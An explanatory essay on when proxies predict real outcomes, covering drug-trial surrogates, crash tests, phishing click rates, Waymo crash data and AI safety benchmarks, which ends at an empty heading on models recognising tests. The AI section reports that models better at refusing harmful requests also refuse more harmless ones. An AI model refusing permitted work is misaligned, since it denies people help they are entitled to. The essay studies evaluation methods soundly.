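A surrogate can mislead even if it lies on the only causal path to the outcome and the treatment has no side effects, because the improvement in the surrogate may be too small or too brief to change the outcome. When Fleming and DeMets wrote, protease inhibitors were new drugs for HIV. They substantially lowered the amount of virus in the blood, but only for a short time, and nobody knew whether that was long enough to help.

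### Compare effects across many trials

A simple way to check a surrogate is to count how often it correctly predicted the outcome. Fleming and DeMets summarise 16 large trials of HIV drugs. CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where the treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. As a test of whether a drug works, CD4 counts therefore had a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 75%. When CD4 counts improved, the treatment helped patients in 54% of trials (7 of 13), hardly better than the 50% across all 16 trials.

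Counting successes and failures ignores how large the effects are. The standard method today is a meta-analysis, which combines many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Researchers fit a line that predicts each trial's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. They then calculate the trial-level R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains. R² is 1 if every trial lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the surrogate effects don't help to predict the outcome effects.

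Buyse and colleagues show that a proxy can predict patients' outcomes but be a poor predictor of a drug's effect on those outcomes. Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If no cancer remains at surgery, doctors call this a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women with a complete response had less than half the risk of relapse or death of the other women (hazard ratio 0.44). But across trials, a drug's effect on the rate of complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

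One possible reason is that doctors act on the surrogate. They may treat women without a complete response more aggressively after surgery. If this works, it helps more women in the group whose first drug was worse, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. Buyse and colleagues call such changes in treatment arguably the most important reason why a surrogate that predicts how patients fare can fail to predict treatment effects.

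### A worked example

Six hypothetical trials of similar drugs measured how much each drug reduced a surrogate and how much it reduced deaths.

| Trial | Reduction in surrogate | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 9% |
| 4 | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 50% | 21% |
| 6 | 60% | 30% |

The best-fitting line is

reduction in deaths = −2 + 0.514 × reduction in surrogate,

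and the R² is 0.89, which looks excellent. Suppose that a seventh drug reduces the surrogate by 20%. The line predicts 8.3% fewer deaths, but the earlier trials didn't lie exactly on the line and the new one probably won't either. For a surrogate reduction of *x* percent, the 95% prediction interval is

predicted reduction ± 2.78 × 3.71 × √(1 + 1/6 + (*x* − 35)² / 1,750).

Here 3.71 is the typical distance of the trials from the line, and 2.78 is the standard multiplier for a line fitted to six trials. The square root grows as *x* moves away from 35, the average surrogate reduction in the six trials. For *x* = 20, the interval runs from a 3.4% increase in deaths to a 20% reduction, so the drug might have no effect on deaths or even increase them.

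The interval first excludes zero when *x* reaches about 26. This is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts any benefit in the outcome. A drug that reduces the surrogate by 40% is well above the threshold, and its predicted reduction in deaths is between 7% and 30%. The new trial's estimate of the surrogate effect is also uncertain, so a careful reader would want the lower end of its confidence interval to be above 26%.

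*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* credits the threshold to Burzykowski and Buyse, who proposed it because R² is hard to interpret when nobody knows which value below 1 is high enough. The threshold can be compared directly with the effect of a new drug. If the six trials lay twice as far from the same line, the R² would be 0.68, which still sounds high, but the threshold would rise to about 49% and only two of the six drugs would exceed it.

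A larger new trial measures the effect on the surrogate more precisely, but unless R² is exactly 1, some uncertainty about the effect on deaths remains however many patients the trial includes. A trial that measures deaths directly has no such limit. The example also ignores sampling error in each earlier trial's estimates of both effects, which a real analysis has to allow for.

The line should also pass through or near zero. *Bivariate network meta-analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* includes this in its definition of a perfect surrogate relationship, in which a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. A line that started well below zero would mean the drugs as a group do some harm that the surrogate doesn't measure.

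### The record of surrogates

Ciani and colleagues found in 2013 that trials with surrogate endpoints reported larger treatment effects than trials with outcomes that matter to patients. They compared separate sets of trials, so the finding doesn't prove that surrogates exaggerate the effect of any given drug. Still, anyone who treats a surrogate effect as an effect on survival will probably overestimate the benefit fairly often.

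Cancer research relies heavily on progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. It takes less time to measure than overall survival, which counts only deaths. Buyse and colleagues report that progression-free survival failed as a surrogate for overall survival in most advanced solid tumours that researchers have checked with data on individual patients. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes a review of 15 validation studies of cancer surrogates by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival.

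The FDA gave bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, according to a Health News Review article that the statistician Gelman quotes on his blog. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided that the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Several trials then found that bevacizumab didn't improve survival and had significant side effects, and the FDA revoked the approval for breast cancer.

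For many other surrogates, evidence is lacking either way. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, no published meta-analysis compared effects on the marker with effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the table doesn't give the strength of the evidence for any of them. Drug developers still use it as a guide when they design trials.

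Even a validated surrogate can lose its predictive power. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free and overall survival was 0.98 in an analysis of 10 trials, which were run when patients had few options after their tumour grew. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues attribute the drop to better treatments after progression, which weaken the link between the first drug's effect and the date of death. The Institute for Progress still describes progression-free survival as highly predictive in colorectal cancer, which fits the older analysis much better than the newer one.

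### Where surrogates work, and what they save

Some surrogates have predicted outcomes well. Lower blood pressure predicts fewer strokes, at least for several established classes of drugs. In the treatment of early HER2-positive breast cancer after surgery, survival without a relapse predicts overall survival with a trial-level R² of 0.85. Cholesterol became more convincing as a surrogate once stronger drugs arrived. In a Scandinavian trial of heart patients, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. But a later drug, torcetrapib, improved both main types of cholesterol when given with a statin, and its trial stopped early because more patients taking it were dying.

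HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has been a better surrogate than CD4 counts. In his 2011 talk, Fleming said that keeping the virus undetectable for a year is probably a fairly reliable surrogate for preventing AIDS illnesses and death, but he limited this to patients with CD4 counts below 150. He called the question much more complicated for newly infected people. A general statement that "viral load predicts survival" would omit how far the virus must fall, for how long and in which patients.

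A good surrogate can shorten a trial by many years. Among the patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, it took about 6 years for 20% to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. The Institute for Progress argues that such delays also affect which drugs companies try to develop, because patents run out while trials are still going on. It cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers, where the FDA relies on quick surrogates in 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where it does so in 53%. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research funding. A list of failed surrogates leaves out patients who never get a drug because nobody developed it, so it overstates the case against using surrogates.

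Fleming replies that surrogates weaken the evidence on safety as well as on benefits. He gives the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses within a year. Doctors later linked it to a rare but serious brain infection. If a trial had shown that the drug kept patients out of wheelchairs, doctors could have weighed this benefit against the risk with much more confidence. Fleming and DeMets would use surrogates mainly in early trials, to choose which drugs to test in large trials that measure real outcomes.

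Much of the disagreement is about what happens after approval. Approving a drug early on a surrogate is a reasonable risk for a serious disease if a later trial measures the outcome and regulators withdraw the drugs that fail. According to the Institute for Progress, cancer drugs usually stay on the market even when later trials find no improvement in survival. Bevacizumab was an exception, because regulators withdrew its approval for breast cancer. The case for early approval is weaker where drugs that fail usually stay on the market.

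### What validation requires

Validation requires many interventions for which researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The number of patients matters less than the number of comparisons. The analysis of HER2-positive breast cancer included 21,480 patients, but they provided only 11 points for fitting the line, and the interval for R² ran from 0.67 to 1.00.

The interventions also need to differ in how much they change the surrogate. If all six drugs in the worked example had reduced it by about 40%, nobody could have estimated the line's slope. Leaving out failed interventions would be worse, since those are the ones that could reveal a bad surrogate.

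A surrogate that passes is valid only for the kinds of intervention that researchers tested. Fleming says researchers should ideally validate each surrogate separately for every class of drugs, because a drug with a new mechanism may have new side effects. Similarly, if researchers validated an AI benchmark on one kind of safeguard, they would ideally validate it again before using it to judge another.

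Collecting the evidence takes a long time even under good conditions. Trials of osteoporosis drugs had measured bone density for decades when researchers began a project in 2013 to qualify it as a surrogate for fractures. The researchers needed no new trials, yet the FDA did not accept bone density as a surrogate until December 2025. A drug that makes bones denser but more brittle, as fluoride did, could still look good by this measure.

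## Compare proxies in road safety and security training

Checking a crash test against deaths is easier than validating most medical surrogates, because a US government database already lists every fatal crash on public roads and each vehicle's identification number shows its model. Companies that train staff to resist fraudulent emails have no comparable record of the damage these emails do, so they mostly count clicks.

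### A crash test that predicted deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, has rated cars in side-crash tests since 2003. A 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. IIHS measures the forces on two dummies and how far the car's side is pushed in, then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

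Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared these ratings with driver deaths from 2000 to 2009. All the cars had standard side airbags, so the study tested whether the ratings predicted deaths beyond what the presence of airbags would predict. The last column of the table adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

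| Rating | Drivers killed | Drivers in left-side crashes | Deaths per 100,000 | Reduction compared with poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 | – |
| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 | 49% |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 | 64% |
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 | 70% |

Before adjustment, the absolute difference between poor and good is 255 deaths per 100,000 crashes, or one death for about every 390 left-side crashes.

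The ratings probably reflect protection in a crash rather than fewer crashes, because the reduction was about the same per crash (73% before adjustment) as per registered vehicle (75%). If it came mainly from cautious drivers buying safer cars and crashing less often, it would have been much larger per registered vehicle. Teoh and Lund did not adjust for crash speed, which could still explain part of the reduction.

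The table uses a version of the rating that leaves out the dummy in the back seat. With the published rating, which includes it, drivers of cars rated marginal had a slightly lower death rate than drivers of cars rated acceptable (126 compared with 135 per 100,000). The published rating also covers protection of the rear passenger, so it predicts driver deaths less precisely.

The rating's score for head and neck injury did not predict deaths. Drivers of cars that scored good on it had about twice the odds of dying as drivers of cars with the lower score of acceptable, although the difference was not statistically significant. The score for the car's structure had the strongest relationship with deaths. An overall score can therefore predict an outcome well even if one of its components does not.

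### A similar test with a much weaker relation

Only 17% of the vehicles tested in 2003 earned a good side rating, but all of those tested in 2010 did, so the rating could no longer help buyers choose between them. The measurements behind the rating may still be useful. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that they were associated with driver deaths, even though at least 75% of the vehicles were already within the range for a good rating on most measures. The paper suggests requiring stronger performance.

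IIHS had the same problem with its older frontal test, so in 2012 it added a harder one, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and a statistically insignificant 5% for marginal ones. In IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), one of the researchers called the effect "big reductions in fatality risk". "Big" is a generous description of 12%, especially compared with the 70% for the side test.

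The 12% figure may understate how well the small overlap test predicts deaths, because the study counted deaths in all frontal crashes. According to Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*, small overlap crashes make up 24% of the crashes that injure or kill drivers of good-rated vehicles. If they also accounted for 24% of frontal deaths in poor-rated cars, and the better designs helped only in those crashes, a 12% reduction in all frontal deaths would mean half as many deaths in small overlap crashes. The side test's 70% figure covers only left-side crashes, which are much closer to what that test simulates. Part of the gap between 12% and 70% may therefore come from which crashes each figure covers.

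### Forecasting crashes from near misses

Crashes at a single junction are too rare to count quickly, so road engineers sometimes count near misses, called traffic conflicts, instead. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Engineers film the junction, find the lowest value in each encounter and count the encounters below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

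The simplest forecast multiplies this count by the number of crashes per conflict at similar junctions. Another method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, and needs no crash records. It treats a crash as an encounter in which the time to collision reaches zero, fits a curve to the near misses and extends the curve to zero. If *n* encounters a week fall below a threshold of *u* seconds, the expected number of crashes a week is

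*n* × (1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ determines how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer to a crash, and ξ determines the shape of the curve. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes *n* × e^(−*u*/σ).

Suppose that 400 encounters in a week fall below 1.5 seconds, 40 below 1 second and 4 below half a second. The count falls tenfold with each half-second, so the curve with ξ = 0 predicts 0.4 crashes a week, or 21 a year. A curve with ξ = −0.1 and σ = 0.24 is also compatible with the data, since it predicts about 39 encounters below 1 second and 2 below half a second, but it predicts only about one crash a year. The forecast depends mostly on the closest encounters, and the engineers observed only four below half a second.

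Such forecasts are also hard to check. If a junction had six crashes in three years, its true average could be from about 0.7 to 4.4 a year, so a forecast wrong by a factor of two may look correct. Comparisons with crash records have given mixed results, and conflict counts are generally more reliable for ranking junctions than for predicting the number of crashes. Some crashes, such as those where a driver falls asleep and hits a tree, have no near-miss equivalent in the data.

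### Phishing training and the click rate

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones to their staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of this kind of training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation.

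The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Each month, every employee received one of ten fake emails. People who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

The training had only a small benefit. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04% of the trained groups. That is an absolute reduction of 1.7 percentage points and a relative reduction of about 12.5%. Ho and colleagues also write that trained users were 9.5% less likely to fail, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.905, which at a baseline of 13.76% means a reduction of about 8%, or 1.1 points. The odds ratio adjusts for differences such as which email people received, and it excludes the first month, before anyone had been trained.

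The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. In the control group, 31.02% clicked on a message about vacation policy, but only 1.62% clicked on one about an Outlook password. A company that sent the first email in January and the second in December could report a 95% fall in clicks without training anyone. Ho and colleagues suggest that differences between emails may explain why some earlier studies without control groups found large benefits.

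The effect may be weak partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who didn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant effect of two kinds of mandatory training in a randomised study of 12,511 employees at a financial technology firm. Click rates rose from 7.0% for emails that raters had judged easy to recognise to 15.0% for hard ones. The control group had only 462 people, so with a click rate of around 10%, the difference between trained and untrained staff would be uncertain by nearly 3 percentage points either way. The study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San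 Diego, so its title overstates the evidence.

### A click is not a breach

Even a perfectly measured click rate is a proxy for breaches. After a click, the victim usually has to enter a password or open a file, and the attacker has to get past any remaining defences. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns at a university. Staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails, but in the campaigns that asked for a login, they submitted their details in 2.99% of cases. Training might change one of these rates without changing the other. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only clicks.

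The click rate can also miss the benefit of an employee quickly reporting a phishing email, which lets the security team block it for everyone else. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the group, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked. Training did not significantly increase this share. Schwartz (2021), writing on Yahoo's company website, argues that the click rate usually measures "email marketing success" rather than security. He recommends measuring actions that would make a real attack succeed, or counting reports.

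None of these studies measured breaches. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea that found fewer security incidents where organisations spent more time on training. Incidents are closer to the outcome that matters, but the finding is only a correlation, and organisations that take training seriously probably have better technical defences too.

### Waymo's crashes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. They are among the few AI systems with enough real use for researchers to compare their rate of harm with that of human drivers. Waymo's latest data release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

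| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 3.10 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.32 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 95% |

By these figures, Waymo avoids one injury crash about every 320,000 miles and one crash with a serious injury or death about every 4.9 million miles. The 95% reduction is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Assuming the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in an earlier release, which covered 170 million miles.

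Results for single cities are much less certain. The release gives a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about two such crashes over the miles driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes there about 15% of the time.

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. It covers surface streets but not freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, and Waymo says no perfect comparison exists.

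Underreporting of human drivers' crashes complicates the comparison with Waymo. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers often don't call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, based on an estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious crashes, and this probably favours human drivers in those comparisons.

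Crash rates also depend on whether they count a two-vehicle collision as one crash or two crashed vehicles. Police reports for 2022 list 5.9 million crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo uses the vehicle rate because it counts crashes per Waymo vehicle. Comparing Waymo with the crash rate instead would understate the human rate by about 40%.

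Some people would prefer a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers in modern cars, since the human average includes drunk drivers and old vehicles. Nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers. In an insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles, which was still under peer review, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars made little difference. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

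The relative reduction depends on the crash rate of the human drivers used for comparison. Waymo had more injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta (0.81) than in Phoenix (0.56), but its relative reduction was larger in Atlanta (87% compared with 71%) because the human benchmark there was more than three times as high.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to measure its effect on deaths alone. As a proxy, it offers a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The road data also combine many software versions, so they describe Waymo's past record better than the safety of its next update.

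### What made the better proxies work

The side test has a clear physical mechanism. A car that crumples less into the cabin leaves the driver more room to survive, in the laboratory and on the road. Teoh and Lund found that cars rated good or acceptable also had lower death rates than those rated poor in other types of crash, which probably would not have happened if manufacturers had merely tuned their cars to the barrier. The mechanism behind the click rate is weaker, because attackers can change their phishing emails when staff learn to recognise the old ones.

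It also matters who records the outcome. Police and a federal agency record road deaths, so IIHS can't improve its results by choosing easier crashes. An employer that runs its own phishing test chooses the email and counts the clicks, so it can lower the click rate by choosing a less convincing email. Waymo is in between because it reports its own crashes, but a federal order requires it to, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

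Finally, researchers have to keep checking their proxies. IIHS compared its side-crash ratings with deaths, later examined the measurements behind those ratings, and added a new frontal crash test when nearly every car passed the old one. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, recommend refining AI tests repeatedly in the same way. They point out that the idea of a safe car has also changed, and in Europe now includes protecting pedestrians and cyclists. A test that only measured the forces on people inside the car could not have shown whether a new design was safer for pedestrians and cyclists.

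## Judge whether AI safety tests track harm

No register covers harm from chatbots and AI agents as completely as the US record covers fatal road crashes. Research on whether AI safety tests track harm has therefore mostly examined the tests' design and whether different tests agree. A few experiments have also compared what models can do in tests with what people achieve when using the models.

### What the benchmarks measure

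Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 (81%) test only risks the designers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, using red teaming or software that keeps altering the prompts. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but usually missing from safety tests, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

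For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so an insult and a workable plan for an attack can count equally. Suppose a model gives 90 mildly harmful answers and 10 very dangerous ones. A safeguard that removes 60 of the mild ones cuts failures by 60%, while one that removes all 10 dangerous ones cuts failures by only 10%, although most people would prefer the second safeguard. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, an industry standard or something similar. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

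Yu and colleagues describe a safety test score as a proxy for a proxy. Designers use a set of prompts to stand in for safety, then summarise the model's behaviour on those prompts as a number. A toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23 has roughly halved, but nobody has shown that users then encounter half as much harm. Yu and colleagues recommend, among other changes, weighting failure rates by how common each kind of request is in real use.

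The counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues treat them as indicative. They also describe how designers built the benchmarks, not whether the scores predict harm. The IIHS side-crash test used one predefined crash and only four grades, yet its ratings predicted driver deaths. A simple, narrow test can be a good proxy, but researchers have to compare its results with the outcome to know whether it is.

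Designers of AI benchmarks often offer little evidence that their tests measure what they are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, most of them not about safety, for construct validity, which is the degree to which a score supports claims about a quality such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks' papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and this could be as weak as the designers suggesting that their test captured users' intentions better. Just 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, since people disagree about what "harmless" means.

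### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can improve just because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rank the models identically, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

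| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
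| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely correlated with general capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

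A safety gain can be real even when the benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues accept, but it may also be more useful to someone planning an attack. The negative correlation for dangerous biological knowledge fits this concern. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would also be unrelated to capability.

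The problem is most serious when a developer compares a new model with an older one. If researchers test the same model with and without a filter, its capability stays the same, so capability can't explain a difference in the results. The Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, can be useful for comparing methods on one model. But across different language models it had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, because it also rewards getting the answer right. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will reliably hold the model constant and want benchmarks designed to stay separate from capability.

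*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks often did not, even when they were supposed to measure the same thing. Correlations between different tests of refusal, or between different tests of bias, were frequently near zero or negative.

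Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other scores in the same category. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) measured something distinct from capability. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so a developer who reports only the first result may be hiding a safeguard's effect on harmless requests.

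The format of a test also affected the ranking. When Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. In one question from BBQ, a common test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for new commercial models.

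Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations between safety tests may only mean that "safety" covers many different things. Two good tests of unrelated harms should not correlate. A strong correlation wouldn't prove much either, because two tests can share a flaw.

### Medical advice from a model and from a person using it

The best direct comparison of a model's test results with its usefulness comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being in one of ten medical situations. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying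 at home to calling an ambulance.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of the people using the models, which works out to roughly 47% of cases.

Choosing what to do bears more directly on harm than naming the condition, and the gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller on that measure. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The fall from 95% to 34% is therefore so large partly because it measures whether the condition was named correctly. Still, access to the models didn't help people on either measure.

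Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, divided the larger gap into steps.

| Test condition | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model answers a description written by doctors | 95% |
| Model answers a single message written by a participant | 83% |
| Model answers in a conversation with a participant | 64% |
| Participant answers after the conversation | 34% |

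A more realistic benchmark could measure the first 31 percentage points of the fall, because they depend on what people type and how the model replies. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the replies, which no set of prompts can measure. The split between the first two steps depends on which condition one changes first. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the numbers apply to other systems.

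The transcripts show some of what went wrong. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the Oxford researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and, for each scenario, compared each model's score with how well people did when using it. Model scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, each played by a language model, did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

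The study is limited evidence about harm because nobody in it was ill, the models are now old, and three models are too few to show whether a better exam score generally makes a model more helpful. But it shows that a test of the model alone can be badly wrong about how well a person will do with the model's help, and many safety claims rely on such tests. Raman and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of health workers. The workers thought their notes were better when a language model had helped, but they were no better at deciding which patients needed a test for conditions such as malaria.

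### Novices in a laboratory

Developers worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons, and they often test for this with questions about virology or laboratory methods. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this more directly. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were switched off.

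The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At a baseline of 6.6%, that interval is compatible with 1.6% to about 17% of novices succeeding with a model's help.

Models at the time already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. The researchers chose these models for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks. But in the laboratory, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

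With only nine successes, the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to data from all five tasks in the study, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The model uses results from each task to improve the estimates for the others, and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

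The study's figure of a 1.4-fold increase is a statistical model's prediction for a "typical" task of this kind, which nobody in the trial attempted. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI assistance helps at all. For a task that 6.6% of novices complete on their own, a ratio of 1.42 would raise the rate to 9.4%. In the trial itself, slightly fewer people completed the sequence with AI models than without them, so it would be wrong to report that the models made people 1.4 times as likely to complete it.

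Some results suggested a real benefit. In cell culture, people with models succeeded more often than the others (68.8% versus 55.3%) and finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models brought a modest benefit but no large increase in completed work.

Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an increase would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests planning such studies around the smallest increase that would matter for safety, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is well below fivefold, but it applies to these novices and to models from mid-2025. Later models may help more.

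Unrestricted access to models made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the work, so the trial doesn't show that a safeguard that lowers a model's score on a virology benchmark would stop many novices. The safeguard may still be worthwhile against more skilled people or with a more capable model. The trial also can't settle whether more novices succeed when models score higher on the benchmark, because everyone in the model group had access to the same top-scoring models.

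### When a model recognises the test

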